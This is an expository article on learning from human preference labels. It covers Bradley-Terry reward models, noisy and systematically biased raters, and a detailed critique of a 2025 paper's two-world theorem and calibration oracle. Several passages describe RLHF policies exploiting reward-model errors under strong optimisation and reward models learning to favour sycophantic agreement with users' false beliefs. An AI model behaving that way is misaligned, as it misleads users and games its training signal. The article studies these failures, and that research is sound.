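# Calibration oracles and targeted queries for preference learning from unreliable human feedback

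## How preference learning works and how its labels go wrong

Preference learning trains a system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Language model developers rely on it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses many such choices to learn how to score answers, then trains the model to produce answers with high scores.

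The people who choose between answers (raters, or annotators) make mistakes, and not all of these are random. On certain kinds of question most raters favour the same wrong answer, and a system trained on their choices learns to favour it too. One proposed remedy is to tell the learner where this happens. A 2025 working paper studied an idealised version, a "calibration oracle" that reports without error whether feedback on a given input is unreliable, and claimed that it lets the learner avoid asking an exponential number of questions. How useful this signal is depends on how the learner uses its labels and on which errors disappear as it collects more labels.

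### From comparisons to a trained model

A rater sees a context x, usually a prompt or a conversation so far, and two responses, A and B. The question of which response is better is called a comparison, and the rater's answer is a preference label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as Anthropic ran it at the time. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, saw two replies at each step, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers fitted a second model to these choices, used its scores as the reward for training the first, and repeated the cycle roughly weekly with fresh labels.

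A preference label is relative. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown.

The model fitted to the labels is the reward model. It gives each response y in context x a number r(x, y), and the usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

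$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater picks A. With no difference the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Fitting reverses the calculation. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best estimate of the difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Fitting can recover only differences between rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book), note that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

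The last step trains the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each context. A language model is such a rule. Training raises the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step. The standard penalty is a multiple, lambda, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The ideal solution has a simple form:

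$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Optimisation multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. When lambda is small, optimisation is strong, and even a slight advantage in reward can determine what the model does.

A policy trained hard enough against a reward model begins to earn reward for that model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples; after that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The check works well for errors specific to one half of the data, but it cannot reveal errors that the raters share, because both halves contain them.

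### Noise, disagreement and systematic error

In one example context, a ten-year-old asks why an aeroplane stays up. Response A explains, with a qualification or two, that the wing pushes air downwards and the air pushes the wing up. Response B says that air passing over the wing's curved top has farther to go, so it must speed up to rejoin the air from below at the back edge. B is wrong, because nothing makes the two streams meet again, but it sounds confident, is tidy and is familiar from schoolbooks.

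Some raters know the physics and prefer A but click on B because they are tired or have misread the screen. This is random noise. Suppose the true chance of choosing A is 73%, and coin flips replace a quarter of the labels. The share for A drops to 67%, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.72. Averaging over enough labels still ranks A above B, but a learner that does not model the noise will underestimate how strongly raters prefer A.

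*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measures how varying amounts of random label corruption affect reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing them. Corrupting 25% of the training labels lowered average accuracy from 0.843 to 0.804, and corrupting all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The losses were larger on reasoning and on difficult chat questions.

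Two other raters may both know that B is wrong and still disagree about which answer is better, because one puts accuracy first and the other thinks a child is better served by a story that is easy to follow. Neither has made a mistake, and more labels would only measure the split between such raters more precisely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives each annotator their own reward function, whereas standard training fits a single one to everyone's labels. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, the fitted reward is the same as if every rater mildly preferred A. Liu and colleagues treat this as a question of whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, or a personal one for each user. There is no fact about which labels are wrong until someone decides whose preference counts.

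Errors can also be systematic. Many raters learned the schoolbook story, believe it, and choose B in good faith. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this "confidence bias" among the common faults of preference data and suggests fact-checking and expert labels to counter it. Adding more raters doesn't fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a result Condorcet published in 1785, which says that when voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each rater instead chooses A, the right answer, only 45% of the time, the same mathematics shows that a larger panel is more likely to choose B, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

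| Labels collected | Chance of a wrong majority, raters right 55% of the time | Chance of a wrong majority, raters right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The reward model also favours B, since a 45% share for A corresponds to a reward difference of −0.20. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 0.39 either way, so the learner cannot yet rule out that A is better. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.04, and the learner confidently ranks B above A even though A is better. Optimisation then enlarges the error. If the reference policy gave A and B equal probability and lambda is 0.1, the trained policy favours B by odds of more than 7 to 1. It picks B over A about 88% of the time, while the raters did so only 55% of the time.

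The table assumes that raters err independently, but raters who share an employer, a region or a textbook may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any single majority harder to predict but does not change the raters' average bias.

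Bias can shift the pooled preference even when it affects only some raters. In a hypothetical case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing a certain response. The pooled preference then moves by three points, from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward difference by about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift. The numbers are illustrative, and they present the effect as a hypothesis for audits to test.

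*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a proof and some measurements concerning sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can take any shape, so neither small samples nor a weak model can explain the result. For a given prompt, the paper considers all pairs of one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, converts the raters' preference in each pair to log-odds, and averages them. If that average favours agreement and the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry form, the learned reward also favours agreement, and light optimisation then makes agreement more frequent.

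To see how often existing reward models have this tilt, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the others. Every prompt contained a planted mistake, so the 30 to 40% figure doesn't estimate how often the tilt appears in everyday use. A reward model may also misjudge a prompt for reasons unrelated to its raters.

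Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested systematic shifts in the labels, and average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. A consistent bias reverses the learned ranking only if it pushes the preference rate across 50%. If raters should favour A 80% of the time but do so only 65% of the time, the learned ranking is still correct, but the learned preference for A is too weak.

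A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen in RLHF. Preferences may not follow from a difference in rewards, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The true reward may also be a function that the reward model cannot represent.

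The aeroplane question shows another way labels go wrong, which is harder to spot because the Bradley-Terry formula fits a split of 45 to 55 perfectly well. The learner wrongly assumes that the difference it has recovered is a difference in quality, and no test of fit will expose this mistake. Misspecified feedback, in this broader sense, means labels from a process that differs systematically from the one the learner assumes, so more labels do not remove the error. The contexts where this error occurs form the hard set, and alpha is the hard set's share of all contexts.

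The common way of modelling unreliable raters does not cover this case. Several methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues give each rater a multiplier on the reward difference, large for an expert and near zero for someone who guesses. A positive multiplier can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it, so it describes only noise. A single number per rater also cannot describe someone who is reliable on cookery but mistaken about wings, so some newer models let reliability vary with the type of context. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar objection to most earlier work on noisy labels, which ties error rates to the class of the label even though complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

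### Choosing which labels to buy

Labels cost money. Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars for human preference data, delivered over about six weeks, as a smaller one. Prompts, by contrast, are plentiful. It therefore helps to count draws and labels separately. A draw is a context that the learner merely sees, and a label is a paid answer to a query from the learner.

In active learning, the learner chooses which comparisons to have labelled. It scores the available comparisons by how much it expects each answer to improve the reward model, requests labels for the most promising ones, refits the model, and repeats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the value of a comparison depends on how much the two responses differ in the features the model uses, and on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a rater picks response A. That product is 0.25 when the outcome is a toss-up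 and about 0.01 when one response is 99% likely to win, so for the same difference in features, the toss-up provides about 25 times as much information. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that also choose which annotator to ask, since one annotator's answer may be more useful than another's.

These scores measure uncertainty about what raters will choose, which is a poor guide to where raters are wrong. On the aeroplane question, the 45 to 55 split gives the comparison a high score, so the learner requests more labels, which confirm B. Had 95% of raters believed the schoolbook story, the learner would soon have become confident and stopped requesting labels. In both cases it needs a trusted label but does not request one. A trusted label is an expensive answer that the learner can take as correct, such as one from an aeronautical engineer or a longer check. Trusted labels are too expensive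 to collect for every context. How many labels would it save to know where the systematic errors lie, and who could know this?

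## The two-world theorem of 2025 and its calibration oracle

In the working paper *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tried to work out how much a learner gains from knowing where its feedback is unreliable. The paper compares misspecified feedback to a compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. One of its two main theorems is a lower bound, which limits how fast any learner can find out what people want on the hard set, the contexts where feedback is unreliable. The other is an upper bound on the number of queries needed once a calibration oracle identifies those contexts.

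Gaikwad posted three versions of the paper between 4 and 15 September 2025, and version 3 is the latest. Version 2 described the lower bound as an impossibility theorem, in which a learner with a limited number of queries and no oracle must lose value in proportion to γ, the separation between two candidate reward functions. Version 3 replaced this with a formula in which the loss also depends on how many contexts the learner has seen. It also replaced version 2's plots with a plan for producing them.

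### Two worlds and one missing bit

The learner receives contexts one at a time, drawn independently from the same distribution, and must learn a policy that chooses between two responses in each context. Suppose a company is training an assistant for schoolchildren, and one question in a hundred offers a choice between an accurate answer and an easier, wrong one, as the aeroplane question does. If these questions make up the hard set, α is 0.01.

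The learner knows two candidate reward functions and lacks only the single bit of information that identifies the true one. Gaikwad calls each possibility a "world". In the plus world, the accurate answer is better on every hard question. In the minus world, the easier story is better, perhaps because the company cares most about keeping children interested. The two functions agree on the other 99% of questions.

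Gaikwad gives a more abstract construction for simulations. Each context is a point in d-dimensional space, and two fixed planes each cut that space in half. The better response depends on which side of the first plane the point falls if the context is ordinary, and which side of the second if it is hard. Moving from the plus world to the minus world reverses the answer on every hard context. The better response varies from one hard context to the next, but the learner still lacks only one bit, which is the world it is in.

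The value of a policy is its average reward over all contexts. A learner that settles on the wrong world, and follows the policy that is optimal there, loses γ in value. The loss arises only on the hard set, so γ equals α times the average reward lost by a wrong choice on a hard context. In the simulated worlds, each wrong choice lowers the reward by exactly 1, so γ equals α. If one context in a hundred is hard, mistaking the world lowers the average reward by 0.01.

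The bias strength ε describes the labels on hard contexts, which Gaikwad's proof codes as 1 or 0, with a 1 counting as evidence for the plus world. The chance of a 1 is ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world, or 60% and 40% when ε is 0.1. In the proof, the learner knows this rule in advance. Labels on ordinary contexts have the same distribution in both worlds, so they carry no information about which one is true.

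When a context arrives, the learner decides whether to buy a label for it, based on everything it has seen so far. It can pass over a context, but it cannot request one from the hard set. After n draws it commits to a policy. The gap is the value of the best policy for the true world minus the expected value of the learner's policy, and both theorems concern whichever world makes this gap larger. Gaikwad uses "query" loosely, for both the contexts the learner sees and the labels it buys, but in the theorems n is the number of draws.

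### Why no learner can be quick

After n draws, the learner has a transcript of the contexts, its decisions about whether to ask for a label, and the labels it received. If transcripts have nearly the same distribution in both worlds, no method can reliably tell the worlds apart from a transcript. Gaikwad's proof gives an upper bound on the difference between the two distributions.

The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity that serves as the penalty in RLHF. For two distributions P and Q over outcomes z, it is

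$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Koehler's university lecture *Information-theoretic lower bounds* (2026) explains the divergence through data compression. Someone who expects data from Q assigns short codes to the outcomes that are common under Q. If the data come from P instead, the divergence is the average extra length per outcome compared with codes designed for P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

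The divergence also measures evidence. Take one label on a hard context, with ε at 0.1. A 1 is one and a half times as likely in the plus world as in the minus world, so it adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to the log-odds in favour of the plus world. A 0 subtracts the same amount. If the plus world is true, 60% of labels are 1s, and the average gain per label is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or about 0.081. Gaikwad writes κ for this average:

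$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon \log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, is a compact way of writing half of that logarithm. For small ε, κ is close to 8ε², so halving the bias strength cuts the information to about a quarter. At ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.020 for a hard label.

The next step uses the chain rule to add up the information in a whole transcript. Koehler again explains the rule through compression. If someone encodes a pair of observations in two stages, the first observation and then the second given the first, the total waste is the waste at the first stage plus the average waste at the second. Applying the rule round by round splits the divergence between two transcripts into one contribution from each round.

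Most of these contributions are zero. Contexts arrive with the same frequencies in both worlds. The learner also follows the same rule for buying labels in both, so its decisions add no information beyond its earlier observations. Ordinary labels contribute nothing either. The total is therefore κ times the expected number of labels the learner buys on hard contexts. A better query strategy can change that number, but it cannot make each hard label more informative.

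Each context is hard with probability α, regardless of what happened earlier, so the learner sees nα hard contexts on average in n draws. Even if it requests a label for every one, the divergence between the two transcripts is at most nακ.

To turn this into a probability of error, Gaikwad uses an inequality that Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved in the late 1970s. Take any rule that reads a transcript and names a world. It can name minus when plus is true, or plus when minus is true. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, the inequality puts the rule's overall chance of error at no less than

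$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-D}$$

where D is the divergence between the two distributions of transcripts. A better-known result, Pinsker's inequality, also limits how well a rule can do, but it gives no information once D exceeds 2. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays above zero however large D becomes, which matters here because the ceiling on D rises with every draw.

Naming the wrong world costs γ, so multiplying γ by the smallest possible chance of error gives the lower bound:

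$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose that the company accepts a gap of η, one tenth of γ, with α at 0.01 and ε at 0.1. Solving the formula for n gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\gamma/4\eta)}{\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)} = \frac{\log 2.5}{0.01 \times 0.0811} \approx 1{,}130$$

In 1,130 draws the learner sees about 11 hard contexts on average. Each of their labels contributes 0.081, for a total of about 0.92. The exponential of −0.92 is about 0.4, and a quarter of that is about 0.1, so a learner with this many draws still names the wrong world at least 10% of the time, averaged over the two worlds. With fewer draws it cannot guarantee the target. Gaikwad also expresses the result as a rate of wrong choices. Since the hard set holds 1% of contexts, a 10% chance of naming the wrong world means that the policy picks the wrong response on at least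 one context in a thousand on average.

Koehler uses the same standard method for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown average payoffs. In that proof, every option pays off half the time, except perhaps one that pays off slightly more often. The learner divides T tries among K options, so if all the options are equal, at least one gets no more than T/K tries on average. Making that option the better one creates a second problem that the learner can barely distinguish from the first. In Gaikwad's theorem, nα corresponds to T/K. The learner there gets little relevant evidence because hard contexts are rare, whereas in the bandit problem it has to divide its tries among the options.

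Gaikwad notes that if labels were numerical ratings instead of choices between two responses, the bound would have the same form, with the average information in a rating from a hard context replacing κ. The same substitution works when the bias is stronger in some hard contexts than in others. The argument depends more on the contexts being independent, because independence limits the expected number of hard ones to nα. Gaikwad leaves open what happens when each context depends on the previous one, as in successive turns of a conversation.

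In the abstract, Gaikwad draws a stronger conclusion, that any learning algorithm needs exponentially many samples, exp(nαε²), to tell the two reward functions apart. The abstract calls this an exponential barrier, although the exponential in the theorem is part of a lower bound on the gap, and that bound shrinks as n grows. Gaikwad uses the barrier to explain why alignment is hard, arguing that slightly biased feedback in rare contexts makes the learning problem intractable for anyone who doesn't know where to look. The paper's "Murphy's Law" is that "the gap always wins unless you actively route around misspecification."

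### What the oracle adds

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question instantly and correctly. Theorists use oracles to find out what would become possible if someone could answer that question. Gaikwad's calibration oracle is a function h of the context alone:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in the hard set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

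For the question about the aeroplane, h returns 1. It does not identify the better answer or the direction in which raters lean.

Gaikwad's calibration oracle concerns whether raters' choices are a reliable guide to what is better. In statistics, however, calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model is calibrated in this usual sense if raters choose response A in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gave A a 70% chance. On the aeroplane question, a reward model that is perfectly calibrated in this usual sense still ranks the wrong answer first, because the raters do.

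Gaikwad also sketches an oracle that returns a score between 0 and 1. The analysis requires only that higher scores be relatively more common among hard contexts than among ordinary ones. The score need not be calibrated in the statistical sense, so 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance that the context is hard.

With the exact oracle, the learner can follow a simple procedure:

1. Draw a context and consult the oracle.
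2. If the oracle returns 0, discard the context. If it returns 1, buy a label.
3. Continue until there are T labels.
4. Take the majority of these labels, settle on the world it favours, and follow the policy that is optimal there.

Each context drawn is hard with probability α, so the learner needs 1/α draws on average to find one hard context and T/α to collect T labels. With α at 0.01, it discards an average of 99 contexts for each one it uses.

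The remaining question is how large T must be. Each label is a vote that favours the true world with probability ½ + ε, and the learner goes wrong when chance turns the majority the other way. A standard inequality for sums of independent, bounded quantities limits the chance of this to exp(−2Tε²). The expected loss is then at most γ exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to the tolerated gap η and solving for T gives the number of labels, and dividing by α gives the expected number of draws:

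$$T = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{draws} = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, γ/η is 10 and log 10 is about 2.303, so the formula gives 2.303/0.02, which rounds up to 116 labels. The learner draws about 11,500 prompts to request those 116 labels.

These 11,500 draws are about ten times the 1,130 in the lower bound. The two numbers need not match, because the lower bound is the minimum for any learner, while the upper bound is a number that is enough for this procedure. The upper bound also relies on a loose inequality, which guarantees that a majority of 116 labels is wrong at most about 10% of the time. If each label is right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the exact chance of a wrong majority is about 1.5%, and around 40 labels would be enough to bring it down to 10%.

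A learner can reduce the number of labels further by not fixing T in advance. Gaikwad suggests a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the evidence after every label and stops once it is strong enough. With ε at 0.1, every vote shifts the log-odds by the same 0.405, so the learner stops when one world leads by a set number of votes. With a required lead of six, it picks the wrong world about 8% of the time and needs about 25 labels on average, or about 2,500 draws. The test ends quickly when early votes agree and needs many labels only when the votes stay close.

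Gaikwad also considers giving the policy a third option on hard contexts while the evidence is still balanced: to abstain and pass the decision to a human, at a fixed penalty. Once the evidence clearly favours one world, the policy decides for itself. This requires a flag on each context when the system is in use, whereas the majority procedure needs the oracle only while the learner is collecting labels.

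Version 2 compares the oracle with less resource-intensive measures that work on the reward signal itself. Developers could average several reward models, subtract a penalty for known faults such as sycophantic phrases, or optimise less strongly. In the version 2 plots, these measures slow the growth of the gap but don't close it. Gaikwad attributes this to the measures adding no information about where the feedback is wrong. Version 3 analyses the same three measures algebraically.

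### Replacing the oracle with a detector

No such oracle exists for real prompts. Gaikwad proposes approximating it with an estimated flag, a classifier that predicts whether a context is hard, and the paper gives three ways to build one.

A residual-based detector starts from an ordinary preference model. The developer sets aside some comparisons as an audit set and measures the residuals, which are the differences between the model's predictions and the recorded answers. A classifier then learns which contexts tend to have large residuals. This method misses the question about the aeroplane if the same raters answered the audit set, because the model predicts their 45 to 55 split correctly and the average residual is close to zero. The model's preference for the wrong answer would show up as an error if an aeronautical engineer had answered instead. Gaikwad does not specify who should label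 the audit set for this detector, but calls for adjudicated comparisons, in which someone has settled the right answer, for estimating ε.

A disagreement-based detector uses two preference models trained on "disjoint views" of the data, such as different sets of features, and flags the contexts where their predictions differ widely. Like the check that Bai and colleagues made with two halves of their data, it misses errors that the raters share.

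An intervention-based detector changes part of a query and asks raters again. Gaikwad describes this as adding counterfactual label queries to test whether labels in a suspect region depart from the pattern expected of unbiased ones. A developer could, for example, rewrite the accurate answer about the aeroplane in a confident tone and the wrong one with qualifications, then see whether the raters switch their preference. If they do, tone is driving the labels. A rater who sincerely believes the wrong explanation would choose it in either tone, so this test would miss the error and the developer would need one aimed at the belief itself. The approach also requires extra labels, and Gaikwad recommends it only "where feasible".

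Two rates describe the quality of an estimated flag. The true positive rate τ is the share of hard contexts that it marks, and the false positive rate φ is the share of ordinary contexts that it marks. The exact oracle has τ = 1 and φ = 0. If the two rates are equal, the flag carries no information about which contexts are hard. In a further theorem, Gaikwad extends the upper bound to imperfect flags by multiplying the number of draws by 1/τ.

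The formulas also require α, ε and γ, which nobody knows beforehand. Gaikwad suggests estimating α by auditing a sample of contexts, ε by comparing raters' labels on flagged contexts with the adjudicated answers, and γ by measuring how much candidate policies differ in value on the hard set. Estimating γ requires some source of true rewards on that set.

Version 3 specifies simulations based on the two-plane construction. Three values of α, two of ε and two of d make twelve settings, each with ten random seeds and a range of values for n. When γ/η is 10, the theorems give the following figures for these settings, none of which depend on d.

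| α | ε | Fewest draws under the lower bound | Draws for the oracle procedure | Labels for the oracle procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4,570 | 46,100 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,130 | 11,500 | 116 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 913 | 9,210 | 461 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 226 | 2,300 | 116 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 457 | 4,610 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 113 | 1,150 | 116 |

With the oracle, the number of labels the learner needs depends on the bias strength and the tolerated gap. The rarity of hard contexts affects only how many contexts the learner must look through.

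The simulations would test three predictions. First, as optimisation against the learned reward becomes stronger, the value according to that reward should keep rising while the true value levels off or falls. Gaikwad attributes this to optimisation drifting towards the hard set. Second, the gap between the two values should widen when hard contexts become 1.5 times or twice as common as in training. Third, a learner that requests labels only where an estimated flag marks the context should reach a given gap with fewer queries than a learner without a flag, and the number of queries should follow the formula for the oracle procedure. Version 3 describes a figure for each prediction but contains only placeholders for the figures and reports no results. In comments accompanying the paper, Gaikwad invites collaborators for large-scale experiments.

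## What the two-world proof does and does not show

There appears to be no published review of Gaikwad's proof, and no correction or reply from Gaikwad since version 3, but the steps are short enough to check by hand. The lower bound is sound if the labels behave as the proof codes them. Under that coding, however, the feedback is weak but not misleading, and the proof does not show that learners without a calibration oracle need an exponential amount of feedback. In a repaired version of the model, the oracle gives a large advantage, but it is polynomial rather than exponential.

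### An exponential in the error

The lower bound on the gap is (γ/4)exp(−nακ), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the running example, where α is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, every 2,840 additional draws reduce this bound by a factor of ten. Reaching a gap of γ/10 takes at least about 1,130 draws, a gap of γ/100 takes 3,970, and a gap of γ/1,000 takes 6,810. The minimum number of draws therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision.

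Since κ is close to 8ε², solving for n gives the first expression below. The second is how many draws are enough for the oracle procedure.

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\log(\gamma/4\eta)}{8\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Both expressions are of order 1/(αε²), so halving α doubles them and halving ε quadruples them. They differ only in a constant factor and in what is inside the logarithm.

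The abstract nevertheless gives the number of samples needed as exp(nαε²), where n is itself the number of samples. Taken literally, this requires n to be at least exp(nαε²). In the example, every n from 2 to about 116,000 meets that requirement and every larger n fails it, so the expression cannot be a minimum sample size. Apart from a constant in the exponent, exp(nαε²) is the factor by which n samples can reduce the loss.

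*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same Bretagnolle-Huber inequality to experiments that test for a preference between alternatives. It reaches the usual conclusion that the information required, measured as a divergence, grows with the logarithm of one over the tolerated error. Halving the tolerated error adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the requirement.

Version 2 had a different problem. Its impossibility theorem gave γ/5 as the minimum loss for a learner with too few queries, but no learner can lose that much when α is below 0.1. In that version γ described the rewards on a single hard context, where the better response earned ½ + γ and the worse one ½ − γ. A policy that chooses wrongly on every hard context therefore loses only 2αγ on average, or 0.02γ when α is 0.01. The last step of the proof also works only when α is above 0.2, which is a strange restriction for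 a theorem about rare contexts. Version 3 fixed both problems by defining γ as a loss averaged over all contexts.

### A hard set the learner already knows

The learner in Gaikwad's model knows both candidate reward functions, which disagree only on hard contexts. It can therefore tell whether a context is hard by working out the better response under each function and checking whether the two differ. This gives the same answer as the calibration oracle, so the learner doesn't need the oracle.

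The divergence calculation leads to the same result. Suppose the oracle's answer is added to the transcript in every round. The hard set is the same in both worlds, so the oracle gives the same answer to the same context in both. By the chain rule, its answers add nothing to the total divergence, which is still at most nακ. The minimum of 1,130 draws therefore applies with or without the oracle.

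A proof that the oracle helps would need a lower bound that applies only to learners without it. Gaikwad proves a lower bound for all learners and an upper bound for learners with the oracle. Both bounds would hold even if the oracle made no difference, and in this model it makes none. A learner that requests a label for every context needs about a hundred labels to get one from the hard set, but even a learner without the oracle can recognise the ordinary contexts and skip them.

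### Which response the raters favour

The feedback model in version 3 describes a label by whether it favours the truly better response. On a hard context, a rater's label does so with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. In the example about the schoolchildren's assistant, ε is 0.1. The accurate answer is better in the plus world, and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the minus world, the easy story is better and raters choose it 40% of the time, so they choose the accurate answer 60% of the time there too.

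The learner observes which answer a rater chose, but not whether that answer was the better one, which is what it is trying to find out. Its labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and the divergence between the two transcripts is zero. The 0.081 per label comes from comparing 60% with 40%, but under this definition those are the probabilities of an event the learner cannot observe.

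*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a limiting case of this for human comparisons. If raters' choices are coin flips whichever response is better, any test has a worst-case error probability of at least one half. The same bound holds whenever the two worlds produce identical label distributions, such as when raters choose a given response 60% of the time in both. Under version 3's definition of the feedback, the worst-case gap therefore stays at γ/2 or more for any number of labels. The calibration oracle cannot reduce it, because knowing that a context is hard does not help identify which world produced the labels. This is a stronger impossibility result than the one Gaikwad set out to prove, and it contradicts the upper bound.

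In version 2, raters on hard contexts usually choose the worse response in both worlds. They choose the accurate answer 40% of the time in the plus world and 60% of the time in the minus world. The labels carry information because these rates differ, but a majority vote indicates the wrong world. With 116 labels, following the majority picks the worse response more than 98% of the time, and adding labels increases that error rate.

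Version 2's proof of the upper bound avoids this result by assuming raters who behave differently from those in the lower bound. It treats the labels on a hard context as a measurement of the true reward difference, which is 2γ in one direction or the other, with a bias of at most 2ε. The measured difference therefore has the right sign whenever γ exceeds ε. In the lower bound, however, the raters lean the wrong way by ε regardless of γ.

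A learner that knows the raters are wrong more often than right can repair the rule by taking the opposite of the majority. The other repair, which matches the coding in version 3's proof, is to let the labels favour a fixed response in one world and the competing response in the other.

| Behaviour of raters on hard contexts | Choose the accurate answer, plus world | Choose the accurate answer, minus world | Result of following the majority |
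|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, as defined | 60% | 60% | Same choice in both worlds, so wrong in one |
| Version 2, lower bound | 40% | 60% | Worse response in both worlds |
| Repaired model | 60% | 40% | Better response in both worlds |

With the repaired labels, κ is right, the majority rule works and 116 labels are enough. But raters now choose the better response 60% of the time in both worlds, so by Condorcet's theorem the majority of a large enough panel is almost always correct. On hard contexts, this feedback is weak evidence, and more labels remove the error, whereas the paper set out to study misspecified feedback.

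The aeroplane question belongs in the first row, with different numbers. Raters remember the same things from school whether the company values accuracy or easy reading, so they would split 45 to 55 in both worlds. The learner cannot infer what the company wants from their labels, however many it collects, so it needs information from another source.

### What a flag saves in the repaired model

The oracle matters only if the learner doesn't know which questions are hard. Suppose every question comes with an accurate answer and an easy one. A random 1% of questions are hard, and their wording doesn't reveal which. Raters split evenly on ordinary questions, where the two answers are equally good. On hard questions, they choose the accurate answer 60% of the time in the plus world and 40% in the minus world. The learner may request at most one label per question.

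A learner with no flag can still pool all its labels and count how often raters chose the accurate answer. In the plus world the expected share is

$$0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.501$$

and in the minus world it is 0.499. In general the share is ½ + αε or ½ − αε, so pooling shrinks the bias strength from ε to αε. Putting αε in place of ε in the formula for the majority rule gives

$$T = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\,\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2.303}{2 \times 0.0001 \times 0.01} \approx 1{,}150{,}000$$

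| Procedure | Draws | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pool every label, no flag | 1,150,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Label only what the oracle marks | 11,500 | 116 |

The oracle cuts draws by a factor of 1/α, or 100, and labels by 1/α², or 10,000. Part of the reduction in labels comes from skipping ordinary questions, which supply 99 of every 100 pooled labels. The rest comes from avoiding the noise those labels add. The pooled sample contains about 11,500 labels on hard questions, a hundred times what the oracle procedure requires, because the learner has to detect their small lean amid the random variation of more than a million labels.

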